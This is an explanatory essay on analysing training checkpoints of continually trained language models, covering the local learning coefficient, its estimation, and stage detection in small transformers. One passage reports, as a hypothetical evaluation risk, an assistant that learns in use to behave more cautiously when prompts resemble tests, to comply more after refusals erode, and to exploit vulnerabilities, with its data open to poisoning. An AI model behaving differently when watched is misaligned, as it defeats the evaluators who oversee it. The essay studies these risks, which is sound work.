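# Analysing training checkpoints when training has no end point

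## Checkpoints, end points and models that keep training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. At each step of training, a program gives the network a batch of examples, measures the error in its predictions (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the examples are passages of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next.

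A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. Engineers save checkpoints so that an interrupted run can resume. Researchers compare them to see how a network acquired its abilities, and several public model families now include them. Pythia, a much-studied family of open language models, comes with checkpoints from step 0, when the network is untrained, to the last step, 143,000.

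The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and a learning-rate schedule changes that rate over a run. Commonly, the rate climbs during a short warmup and later falls towards zero. Lowering it is called annealing. While the rate is high, the weights jump around within a region of low loss, and as it falls they settle. Engineers can plan the fall only if they know roughly when the run will stop, so an ordinary schedule has an end point, which consists of a planned last step and the final model it produces. A model that trains indefinitely has no last step, and its checkpoints are mostly unannealed, meaning they were saved while the rate was still high.

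Researchers look for features and mechanisms inside a checkpoint. Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one concept, such as the colour blue. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that a feature must predict when the concept is present, and that strengthening or suppressing the feature must change the model's behaviour to match. Single neurons rarely qualify because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary.

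A mechanism is the set of activations, features and computations that together produce a behaviour. The standard example is the induction head. Given the sequence A B C A B, two attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) together find the earlier A B and predict C. Barez and colleagues recount that in the models Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, this ability appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, along with a sharp improvement in the use of earlier context. Researchers can find the heads in the finished model, but they can't tell from it when the heads formed.

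### What developmental interpretability set out to do

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, usually examines fully trained networks. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed studying how structure forms during training instead. Their proposal followed a first summit between AI alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings give the same function.

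The proposal rests on phase transitions. In singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner holds a probability distribution over possible weights, and as data accumulate that distribution can jump to a region of weight space with a better balance of accuracy and complexity. The conjecture is that most of the sudden changes researchers had seen during training were transitions of this kind. The analogy has an acknowledged gap, because physics has no phase transition for an individual particle, and a single training run is like a single particle. The reason given for expecting a connection anyway is that the same loss landscape shapes both Bayesian learning and training. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" much more loosely, for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, whether or not it is abrupt.

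The founders wanted to explain "the final trained network" through the transitions that led to it. They took the programme's name from developmental biology, which explains a grown organism by the steps from the embryo. This comparison builds an end point into the programme, because it treats a finished training run like a mature organism and each transition as a step towards a known result.

Other parts of the programme do not need training to end. For AI safety, the founders hoped to detect structural changes as they happen, trace them to a subset of the weights and, ideally, stop training when a dangerous capability begins to form. The commenter johnswentworth gave a stronger reason to focus on transitions. Observers can extrapolate between transitions, when a model changes slowly, but extrapolation fails during them, so safety work has to catch them. This argument also applies to a model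 that never finishes training. Vanessa Kosoy, who later reviewed the statement and thought highly of the agenda, was less convinced that phase transitions should be central. She also noted that the theory describes ideal Bayesian inference, and that nobody had yet connected it to the gradient descent used to train real networks.

The founders also listed ways their approach could fail. Important structures might rarely form in transitions, transitions might be too frequent to sort, or each transition might involve most of the network. The structures might also stay too isolated from one another to explain the final model, which is the only one of these worries that assumes there is a final model.

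Writing three years later, Barez and colleagues say the programme's central result is that the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss, changes at points in training that coincide with identifiable developmental events. They call the evidence largely retrospective, because researchers match the changes to known events after training is over and nobody has yet demonstrated a prediction made in advance. They also state the assumption most plainly: "The model that matters is the one deployed at the end of training". This is reasonable for a model that is released only once.

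### Frozen models and models that learn in use

For most language models in use today, developers train the model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts this with learning during deployment, using an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. The frozen CodeBot learns from code repositories up to some cutoff date, and then its weights stay the same through months of use. Eventually the developers collect feedback, train a second version, evaluate it and replace the first. The learning CodeBot starts out the same, but its weights change whenever a user accepts a suggestion, rejects one or supplies a correction, so six months after release it is no longer the model that the evaluators tested.

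A model can use memory without changing its weights, as when an assistant looks up a document or recalls a user's name. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts anything that persists and influences later behaviour as learning during deployment, whether the system stores it in the weights or in some other writable state. The system in *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, 2026) learns by that definition, although its weights never change. It pairs frozen models with an external memory that distils each episode of work into written rules, and success rates rose as the memory filled while a baseline without it stayed flat. Any two checkpoints of the system's model would be identical, so comparing them could not explain the change in behaviour. Checkpoint analysis therefore bears only on learning that alters the weights.

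Such learning undermines evaluation because test results for a frozen snapshot apply to the deployed model only while its weights stay the same. The Initiative describes how CodeBot could change in use without anyone attacking it. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with the assistant for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Most users who push back on a refusal have good reasons, so training on user satisfaction makes the assistant more willing to comply. The model may even learn to behave more cautiously when a prompt resembles a test. Constantly repeating the tests creates another problem, since they can become part of the data from which the model learns.

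*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists deliberate poisoning of the data by malicious users as a risk, alongside accidental loss of safety training. The difficulty extends beyond safety. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a released checkpoint gathers benchmark reports, red-team reviews (tests by people who try to make the model misbehave), integration tests and outside sign-offs, all of which refer to one specific set of stored numbers. Changing the numbers invalidates all of that work, and the paper treats this loss of certification, ahead of computing time, as the main limit on learning after release.

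These arguments show that an evaluation can go out of date, but not how quickly. CodeBot is hypothetical, and the Initiative itself expects continual learning in frontier models to be some way off. An update might leave almost every test result intact, or it might remove a refusal overnight. Telling which has happened requires measuring what changed. The Initiative suggests checking whether the mechanisms inside the model that implement refusal are still there after the latest updates, but adds that current interpretability methods assume a model that isn't changing.

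Permanently freezing the weights is one solution, but it has drawbacks. *Position* (2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement learning (training by reward), argues that conditions keep shifting after release and that training a model and then freezing it "only delays" the problem. One of its examples is coding assistants, which still receive a reward signal after deployment from the rate at which users accept their suggestions.

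A series of dated releases changes over time, but each release has an end point, because the developers finish it, test it and leave it alone until the next one some months later. Continuous updating has no such end points. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI built in, works somewhere between the two. Its Tab model predicts the user's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. By the company's account, it rolls out new versions frequently throughout the day and trains on which suggestions users accepted or rejected. For its assistant Composer, Cursor describes a cycle that produces a new checkpoint every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint, distils them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights and deploys the result.

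That pace comes to about 34 checkpoints a week. Each checkpoint's weights stay fixed while it is in service, so an evaluator has a fixed model to test for five hours. Users' reactions to it then shape the next checkpoint, and none is planned as the last. A live model is one that its developers are still updating with no final version planned, whether the updates arrive every second or every five hours.

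### Six places where an end point enters

Researchers developed most methods for analysing checkpoints using training runs that had finished, and these methods depend on the end point in several ways. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) fitted sparse autoencoders to two Pythia models at seven checkpoints, then matched features between neighbouring checkpoints by how similarly they responded to the same 20,000 token positions. They counted a feature as surviving if an unbroken chain of matches led from step 1,000 to step 143,000, the final step. In the smaller model, 43% of the features in the top quarter by firing entropy (roughly, those whose activity was spread most widely) survived, compared with 0.6% in the bottom quarter.

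The matching needs only two neighbouring checkpoints, so it would work on a model that is still training, but the survival rate depends on the last step. If the run had continued, more of the same features could have disappeared, and the 43% could only have stayed level or fallen.

Time itself is the other case. Stecher and colleagues report that features form, vanish and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. The 1% is 1,000 steps out of 143,000, and in a run ten times as long the same steps would be less than a tenth of 1%. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) makes the dependence explicit by placing each step $t$ on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 at the first checkpoint to 1 at the last:

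$$\tau = \frac{L(t) - L(t_{\text{first}})}{L(t_{\text{last}}) - L(t_{\text{first}})}, \qquad \text{where } L(s) = \log_{10}(s+1)$$

The paper then sorts features into types partly by where they peak on this scale. A "transitional" feature, for example, has to peak between 0.35 and 0.65. In a run that starts at step 0 and ends at step 143,000, a feature that peaks at step 3,000 has its peak at 0.67, outside the band. Extending the run to 1,430,000 steps moves the same peak to 0.56, inside the band, although nothing about the feature's first 143,000 steps has changed.

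*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has three more dependences. It divides training into stages using the local learning coefficient. Because the estimates were noisy, it first fits a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through scattered points, and puts the stage boundaries where the curve levels off. The smoothed value at any checkpoint therefore depends on later checkpoints. The coefficient's definition also requires a local minimum of the loss, a point from which no small change of the weights lowers the loss, and the loss must be an average over one unchanging distribution of data. The remaining dependence is on which checkpoints someone chooses for fitting a dictionary. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders fitted to several chosen checkpoints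 at once.

| Where the end point enters | Example | On a live model |
|---|---|---|
| The model on which researchers fit a dictionary | *Crosscoding Through Time*: one dictionary for Pythia checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens | Training continues past the latest checkpoint in the dictionary |
| The test of survival | Stecher and colleagues: 43% of one group of features lasted to step 143,000 | "Lasted to the end" becomes "has lasted so far" |
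| The unit of time | Stecher and colleagues: "the first 1% of training" | There is no total to divide by |
| Later data that smooth a curve | Hoogland and colleagues: a Gaussian process fitted to the whole curve before they mark stages | The newest checkpoint has no later neighbours, and a boundary near it may move |
| Annealed weights | The local learning coefficient: its definition needs a local minimum, which weights approach as the learning rate falls | The rate stays up and the weights keep moving |
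| A fixed data distribution | Hoogland and colleagues: one loss, over text from a single corpus, for every checkpoint | New data change the loss itself |

Some of these are habits of reporting. A researcher can count steps or tokens instead of percentages and lose nothing. Others sit inside the definition of the quantity, and no change of units removes them. Three questions sort the cases:

- Does the measurement have a meaning on a live model? Survival to the last step has none. A match between two neighbouring checkpoints does.
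- Can anyone compute it as training goes, from only the checkpoints saved so far? Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive their measures of a forming mechanism from the completed mechanism, and then apply them backwards to earlier checkpoints. While the mechanism is still forming, there is nothing to derive them from.
- Can researchers attribute a change in it to a cause? If CodeBot's refusal mechanism weakens over a month, the users' reactions may be responsible, or the same weakening might have come with another month of training on the old data. A single sequence of checkpoints fits both explanations.

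## Theory: the local learning coefficient when data and weights keep moving

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined for settled weights and a fixed data distribution, but in continual training both the weights and the data keep changing. Researchers still estimate LLCs for weights that have not settled, and the estimates often look sensible. The theory partly explains why, but it also gives reasons to distrust the estimates once the data start to change.

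### Measuring the room around a minimum

Let $w^*$ be a set of weights at a local minimum. For a small tolerance $\epsilon$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\epsilon$. The volume shrinks as the tolerance does. The statistician Sumio Watanabe found the law it follows in models with redundant weights, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, applied that law to the neighbourhood of a single minimum:

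$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The constant $c$ depends on the steepness of the valley, and $m$ is a positive integer called the multiplicity. In the simplest cases $m$ is 1 and the logarithm drops out.

If a model has a single weight and its loss is $w^2$, the weights within tolerance run from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $V(\epsilon) = 2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and the exponent $\lambda$ is $1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, then $V(\epsilon) = 2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first interval 100-fold and the second only 10-fold. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing to $\lambda$.

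When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, their contributions to the LLC add up. For example, the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has an LLC of 1. A model with $d$ weights that all behave like $w^2$ has an LLC of $d/2$, the largest possible value. Neural networks have many redundant weights, so their LLC is usually lower. Steepness doesn't affect the LLC, since $100w^2$ describes a much narrower valley than $w^2$ but has the same exponent. Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves.

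### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Exact calculation is out of reach for real networks. The algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) handles models with two weights. For anything larger, researchers disturb the weights at random and measure how much the loss rises:

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

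Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ data samples, and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature that sets how strongly the loss confines the disturbed weights. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over weights $w$ near $w^*$, with low-loss settings counting for more. The formula gives the right answers in the one-weight cases. With loss $w^2$, the average loss of the disturbed weight is $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. With $w^4$, the same steps give 1/4.

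The disturbed weights come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a procedure that resembles training with added noise. It starts at $w^*$ and repeats the step

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\left[-n\beta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\right] + \mathcal{N}(0, \eta)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first term moves the weights downhill on a small batch of data, the second pulls them back towards $w^*$ with strength $\gamma$ (the localization strength), and the third adds random noise. One run of such steps is a chain. Researchers usually run several chains with different noise, discard the early steps of each, called the burn-in, and average the loss over the rest.

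The theoretically recommended value is $\beta = 1/\log n$. Hoogland and colleagues found that with large $n$ this requires very small steps. With steps that small, the gradient outweighs the noise and the chains have to be longer. They replaced $n$ with the batch size of 100, which gives $n\beta \approx 21.7$. Furman and Lau (2024) report in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that steps that are too small keep the chain from reaching equilibrium and make the estimate too low, and steps that are too large make the sampler unstable.

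The localization strength is a compromise, and a one-weight calculation shows what it costs. For a loss of $aw^2$, the pull towards $w^*$ changes the expected estimate from 1/2 to

$$\frac{a\,n\beta}{2a\,n\beta + \gamma}$$

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) uses $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$ on the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. At those settings, a weight with loss $w^2$ adds about 0.03 to the estimated LLC instead of its true value, 0.5. A weight with loss $15w^2$ adds 0.25, which is the true value for $w^4$. The LLC does not depend on steepness, but an estimate made under strong localization does, so the estimate may change between two checkpoints only because the valley became steeper.

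Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of their larger language model, which had about 3 million weights. This took around 200 GPU-hours over the whole training run. Later runs with fewer chains took about 2 hours each on TPUs, Google's machine-learning processors. Furman and Lau used up to 50,000 steps per chain and discarded the first 90%. Hoogland and colleagues found that the compute required grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a large model needs short chains, like the 100-step chains Chen and Murfet report for Pythia.

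Calibration may be a greater obstacle than computing time on a live model. Hoogland and colleagues chose their settings with a grid search on final checkpoints and then checked them on earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can make the sampler diverge at the start. Furman and Lau retuned for each model size. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for one small network with calibrated settings. Settings carried over to another variant without retuning gave 157 ± 57, and the chains disagreed with one another. A live model has no final checkpoint to calibrate on. If its operators retune as it changes, the new estimates are not comparable with the old ones, so they have to keep the earlier checkpoints and measure them again with the new settings.

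Researchers can check an estimate only where they know the true value. Furman and Lau tested the method on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by matrices, and for which a mathematical result gives the exact coefficient. The estimates agreed with it in networks of up to 100 million weights. No such result exists for transformers, the networks behind current language models, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* notes that SGLD-based estimation has no theoretical guarantee of convergence. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore trust the order of two estimates more than their values.

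### When the weights are not at a minimum

The definition fails if the loss falls in some direction from $w^*$, because weights in that direction count as within tolerance however small the tolerance is. $V(\epsilon)$ then approaches a fixed volume instead of zero, so the exponent is zero whatever the network has learned.

The estimator returns a number for any weights, so the problem is easy to miss. If the localization is too weak, the chain can move to a region of lower loss. Suppose the loss at $w^*$ is 3.00 and $n\beta$ is 21.7. A chain that stays in the valley and averages a loss of 3.50 gives an estimate of about 10.9. A chain that escapes at once and averages 2.90 gives −2.2, which is clearly an error because an LLC can't be negative. A chain that escapes halfway through and averages 3.20 gives 4.3, which could be mistaken for a valid estimate for a simpler model. Hoogland and colleagues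 recommend plotting the running estimate against the number of steps to catch such escapes, as well as chains that diverge or never converge.

In an appendix on estimates away from minima, Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their weights were typically not at a minimum and that it is surprising the method works at all. They carried on because in 2023 Chen and colleagues had obtained sensible estimates throughout the training of small autoencoders, and because their own estimates were stable when the localization was strong enough. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, since a strong pull towards $w^*$ keeps the sampler close to $w^*$ and would produce stable numbers in any case.

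To explain the success, they conjecture that training may be in a "stably evolving equilibrium". On this view, the weights at each moment sit at a critical point (a place where the slope is zero) of some landscape other than the true loss, and the estimator measures the LLC of that landscape. The idea would suit live models because it does not require training to end, but the weights must keep up with the landscape as it moves. Nobody has worked out how fast the landscape can move before the weights fall behind. A live model's weights may well lag, because its learning rate stays high and its data change.

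Another approach is to change the loss so that the current weights $w^*$ minimize it. Furman and Lau did this in one experiment by replacing the training labels with the network's own current outputs. Any change to the weights that alters the outputs then raises the loss, so $w^*$ is a global minimum at every step of training. As a deep linear network learned a target one dimension at a time, the estimated coefficient rose at each transition. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) similarly measures the volume of nearby weights that keep the network's outputs close to the current ones. Its method needs fewer samples than SGLD and no localizing term.

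Both methods could run on an unannealed checkpoint. They measure how many ways the weights can vary without changing the model's current behaviour, whether that behaviour is good or bad. They do not measure how well the model fits its data, so their estimates cannot predict which solution training will favour.

### How new data can move a transition

The LLC matters for predicting transitions because of Watanabe's free energy formula. For a region of weight space around a minimum with loss $L$ and coefficient $\lambda$, after $n$ samples, the free energy is approximately

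$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

A Bayesian learner puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest free energy, which has two main terms. The first penalises poor fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly, so as data accumulate the learner comes to favour more complex regions that fit better.

In an invented example, region A has loss 0.02 and LLC 10, while region B has loss 0.01 and LLC 30. Their free energies are equal when $0.01n = 20\log n$, at about 19,800 samples. The posterior then switches quickly from A to B, and a thousand samples later the odds in favour of B are already about 8,000 to 1. If the data change so that B's loss rises to 0.015 while A's loss and both coefficients stay the same, and all the samples come from the new distribution, the switch happens at about 42,600 samples.

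| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B, old data | Free energy of B, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 292 | 376 | 426 |
| 30,000 | 703 | 609 | 759 |
| 50,000 | 1,108 | 825 | 1,075 |

After 30,000 samples, a learner on the old data has moved to B, while a learner with the same architecture on the new data is still in A. Changing the data alone can therefore move a transition. A live model will usually have seen a mixture of old and new data. If the first 10,000 samples came from the old distribution and the rest from the new one, adding up the losses puts the switch from A to B at about 31,400 samples. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that every sample comes from one distribution.

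New data can change the coefficients as well. If B's LLC fell from 30 to 20 while its loss rose to 0.015, the switch would return to about 19,800, and its timing would not reveal that the data had changed. Among solutions with equal loss, the LLC alone determines which one the posterior favours, and *Patterning* (2026) applies this to a choice between several algorithms.

On fixed data, the loss term in the formula eventually outweighs any difference in complexity. If there are finitely many regions, the learner reaches the one with the lowest loss and makes no further transitions, even if training continues. New data can change the ranking of the regions at any time, so transitions may continue indefinitely.

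As Kosoy and *Math for AI safety* (2026) note, the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't carry over directly to gradient descent. The 2023 work on autoencoders found rapid transitions under both kinds of learning, and Hoogland and colleagues relied on the analogy between them to divide training into stages. The analogy is weaker for a live model. A Bayesian learner weights every sample equally regardless of order, but gradient descent can overwrite what it learned from older data, and then it is unclear what $n$ should be. The example shows that new data can shift a transition, but we can't use it to forecast when a real model will go through one.

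### An LLC belongs to a data distribution

Lau and colleagues point out that the exponent depends on the data distribution, so the same weights can have different LLCs on different data. In classical models the exponent is always half the number of weights. Suppose one weight affects only predictions of prose, with loss $w_1^2$, and another affects only predictions of code, with loss $w_2^2$. On prose alone the second weight is unused and the LLC is 1/2. On a mixture of prose and code the LLC is 1, even if only 1% of the mixture is code, because the share of code changes the steepness of the loss but not the exponent.

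Wang and colleagues use this dependence in their refined LLC, which is defined for a chosen data distribution $q'$ and a chosen component of the network, such as one attention head. The distribution $q'$ need not be the training distribution. To estimate the refined LLC, they run SGLD on only that component's weights, with batches drawn from $q'$. If the component is the whole network, the result is a data-refined LLC.

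They applied this to a small two-layer transformer of the kind Hoogland and colleagues had studied. Its two induction heads had almost identical coefficients at the end of training when measured on the pretraining text. On code from GitHub, one head had a clearly higher coefficient, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. The researchers then disabled each head in turn. The predictions that got worse most without the head with the higher coefficient tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

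In another test, Wang and colleagues used text generated by a one-layer transformer as the data for every checkpoint. Such a model can predict only simple combinations of tokens, so the refined coefficients showed how much of each head was used for them. Early in training, the values were similar to those on the full pretraining text, but they fell relative to them from about the third of five stages. Wang and colleagues concluded that some first-layer heads were losing simple patterns as they began to support heads in the second layer.

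LLC estimates can almost entirely miss a rare pattern that contributes to the true LLC. In the mixture with 1% code, the weight that affects only code adds 1/2 to the true LLC, but it would add about 0.0003 to an estimate made with the settings Chen and Murfet report for Pythia.

Chen and Murfet proved a general version of this effect. They break the distribution of text into patterns, which they call modes, and rank them by strength. One of the strongest in their sample of web text and other sources is that "to" follows phrases such as "in response" and "in order". In the simplest case, where a token only ever follows one other token, the strength is the square root of the pair's probability. A pair that occurs once in 10,000 tokens has strength 0.01.

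They then remove the weakest modes and compare LLC estimates on the original and simplified distributions. Suppose that, wherever the sampler goes, the simplification changes the gradient of the loss by less than $A$ and the loss itself by less than $B$. With enough data and a constant step size, the two estimates then very probably differ by less than about

$$\frac{n\beta\,Q\,A}{\gamma/(n\beta) - M} + 2n\beta B$$

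where $Q$ limits how steep the loss is and $M$ limits how quickly its slope changes. When $A$ and $B$ are small, the estimates can't tell the distributions apart. Raising $\beta$ loosens the bound, so weaker patterns can register, and Chen and Murfet compare the inverse temperature to a resolution dial.

The theorem requires $M$ to be below $\gamma/(n\beta)$, which is 30 at the Pythia settings. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of $M$ for large transformers. The nearest figure was a maximum curvature of about 150 in an image network with 270,000 weights, so the condition may fail at the settings they use. They suggest halving $n\beta$ and doubling $\gamma$, which would raise the limit to 120.

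The result partly explains why estimates work away from a minimum. A model that has learned only the strong patterns may be close to a minimum of the loss on those patterns, which is roughly the loss the estimator measures. Chen and Murfet say that this does not completely resolve the question. The explanation would also help least just after a shift in the data, when the patterns the model has yet to learn may be strong. If new material is rare enough, a live model could learn from it without the estimate changing.

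### What an LLC on fixed probe data would mean

One option for a live model is to fix a set of probe data and estimate the LLC on it at every checkpoint. If the sampler settings also stay the same, any difference between two checkpoints' estimates comes from the weights or from the sampler's randomness. Hoogland and colleagues reduced the noise further by reusing the random seed, so that the chains used the same batches and injected noise at each checkpoint.

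An estimate on the current training data would mix the effects of changing weights and changing data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rises from 40 to 55 over a month. The old weights might give 46 on the new data, and the new weights 41 on the old data. The new weights are then hardly more complex on the old data. Of the 15-point rise, 6 points would have appeared without any training because the data changed, and the other 9 reflect what the model has learned about the new data. These four estimates are enough to separate the two effects, provided someone has kept the old weights and a sample of the old data.

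The fixed-probe number would not be the coefficient in the free energy formula for current training, so we couldn't use it to tell that a transition was near. It would also miss any ability that the probe data do not exercise. For example, if CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, became better at exploiting vulnerabilities, a probe made of ordinary code might not detect the improvement. We also couldn't tell from the number alone what caused it to change.

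Wang and colleagues' definition also requires the weights to be at a local minimum of the loss on the probe data, which is a stronger condition than being at a minimum of the training loss. Weights trained on a broad mixture are rarely the best nearby weights for code alone. In a model that is still training, this mismatch could grow as the training data move away from the probe data, and the sampler would find more and more nearby weights with lower probe loss. The estimate would then fall because the model was forgetting the probe data, and an observer might conclude that the model had become simpler. Recording the probe loss alongside the estimate would help to distinguish forgetting from simplification, since forgetting raises that loss.

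Replacing the labels with the model's own outputs, as Furman and Lau do, would put every checkpoint at a minimum of the loss on the probe inputs. The labels would then change from one checkpoint to the next, and a model that had become worse at the task could still have a high or low local learning coefficient. Furman and Lau tested the method on deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs.

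## Small models trained to a fixed end: what counts as a stage

If training moves a model between regions of weight space with different local learning coefficients (LLCs), a curve of LLC estimates over time should show when it moves. Hoogland and colleagues trained two small transformers for a fixed number of steps and used these curves to divide each run into stages. This is the best-documented case of stage detection by the LLC.

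### Two training runs, ten stages

The larger model is a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and about 3.4 million weights. The researchers trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text, and for most of the analysis they used a checkpoint every 100 steps. They kept the learning rate constant, so even the last checkpoint is unannealed. The run ended only because they stopped it.

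The smaller model has about 52,000 weights and learned an artificial regression task. Each sequence has its own hidden rule, four random numbers that determine how inputs map to outputs, with some noise added. The model is given a few examples and must infer the rule from them to predict the next output. This is a simple form of in-context learning, the use of earlier parts of an input to predict later ones. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with a learning rate that rose for the first half and fell for the second.

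For each model, the researchers fitted a Gaussian process to the LLC estimates and put a stage boundary wherever the curve's slope against the logarithm of the step number was zero. Some plateaus never become completely flat, so they also accepted points where the slope was at its smallest and below a set tolerance. They chose plateaus because they expected a model to pause near one solution before moving towards another, so each stage is a period of change between two pauses. Other researchers put the boundary at the moment of fastest change, which would fall in the middle of one of these stages.

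| Stage | Steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The language model predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token begin to form; the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
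| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The regression model makes the best guess possible without the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Many weights in the last normalization layer shrink to zero; the LLC falls |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The shrinkage spreads to earlier layers; the LLC falls |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | No significant change found |

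Separate measurements support these descriptions. For LM1, the researchers compared the model's predictions with a table of which token tends to follow which, and the match was closest near step 900. For LM2, removing the model's information about token positions made almost no difference to its predictions before step 900 and made them worse afterwards. For LM4, they subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th, and the difference became more negative as the model got better at using earlier text.

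The theory does not fully explain why the LLC fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4, because the transitions it describes usually raise the LLC. In the regression model, the shrinking weights offer a partial explanation, because other weights stop mattering once the normalization weights they depend on reach zero. Annealing can't have started the fall, since the learning rate was still rising at step 40,000. During these stages, the model became worse at inputs much larger than usual, although it kept improving on typical ones. Hoogland and colleagues have no comparable explanation for LM3. They note that a lower LLC at the same loss would reduce the free energy, and they leave a full explanation as an open problem.

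LM5 takes up two-thirds of the language model's run. It starts at a plateau in the LLC curve and ends simply where training stopped. The researchers trained the model with five random seeds, which varied the initial weights and data order. LM1 to LM4 appeared in every run, but in three of the five the procedure split LM5 further. They drew no conclusion from the splits because the estimates were noisy late in training. A model still in training always has a latest stage like LM5, with a beginning but no measured end.

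They call the two models case studies and say that other architectures, data or training settings may produce different development. The numbering of the stages changed in a one-layer language model they also trained. It learned which token follows which by step 900, just as the two-layer model did, but its LLC had already started to fall at about step 400, so step 900 was its second boundary. The boundaries found also depend on the measurement. When they tracked the curvature of the regression model's loss instead of its LLC, they found only one of the four boundaries.

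The researchers found the boundaries first and then looked for changes that coincided with them. This weakens the evidence, because in a stage 5,600 steps long anyone with enough metrics will probably find something. The evidence for LM4 is stronger because Olsson and colleagues had already defined the scores for induction heads and in-context learning in 2022. All the evidence is correlational, and Hoogland and colleagues say that a causal link between the LLC and the changes inside the models remains to be established.

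### A second measurement of the same language model

Any single measurement may miss changes, so a second one is a useful check. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same language model with susceptibilities, a measure that *Structural Inference* (2025) had introduced. A susceptibility relates one attention head, $C$, to one token $y$ that follows a context $x$:

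$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\right]$$

The covariance is over random changes to the weights, drawn by the same kind of sampler that estimates the LLC. $\phi_C$ is the rise in the average loss $L$ when only head $C$ changes, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. If the changes that damage the head also raise the loss on this token more than they raise the average loss, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely.

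The researchers calculated 16 susceptibilities, one per head, for each of 260,000 tokens. They plotted the tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 using UMAP, which turns long lists of numbers into a picture while trying to keep neighbours together. At step 900, about 99% of the variation lay along one direction, which showed whether the heads as a group made a token more or less likely. Tokens that complete a repeated pattern, the kind induction heads predict, separated from the others between steps 9,000 and 17,500, which matches LM4. However, the pictures are not independent evidence for the boundaries, because the researchers chose the four checkpoints from the LLC stages.

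They also tracked the average susceptibility for each type of token during training, and these curves give a less precise date. The values for repeated patterns began to rise slowly around step 2,000, in LM2, and sped up some time before step 10,000. A measure of how strongly the weights of the relevant heads connect also increased from about step 2,000, but scores based on where the heads attend changed mostly in LM4. The circuit's start could therefore be dated to step 2,000 or step 8,500, depending on the measurement.

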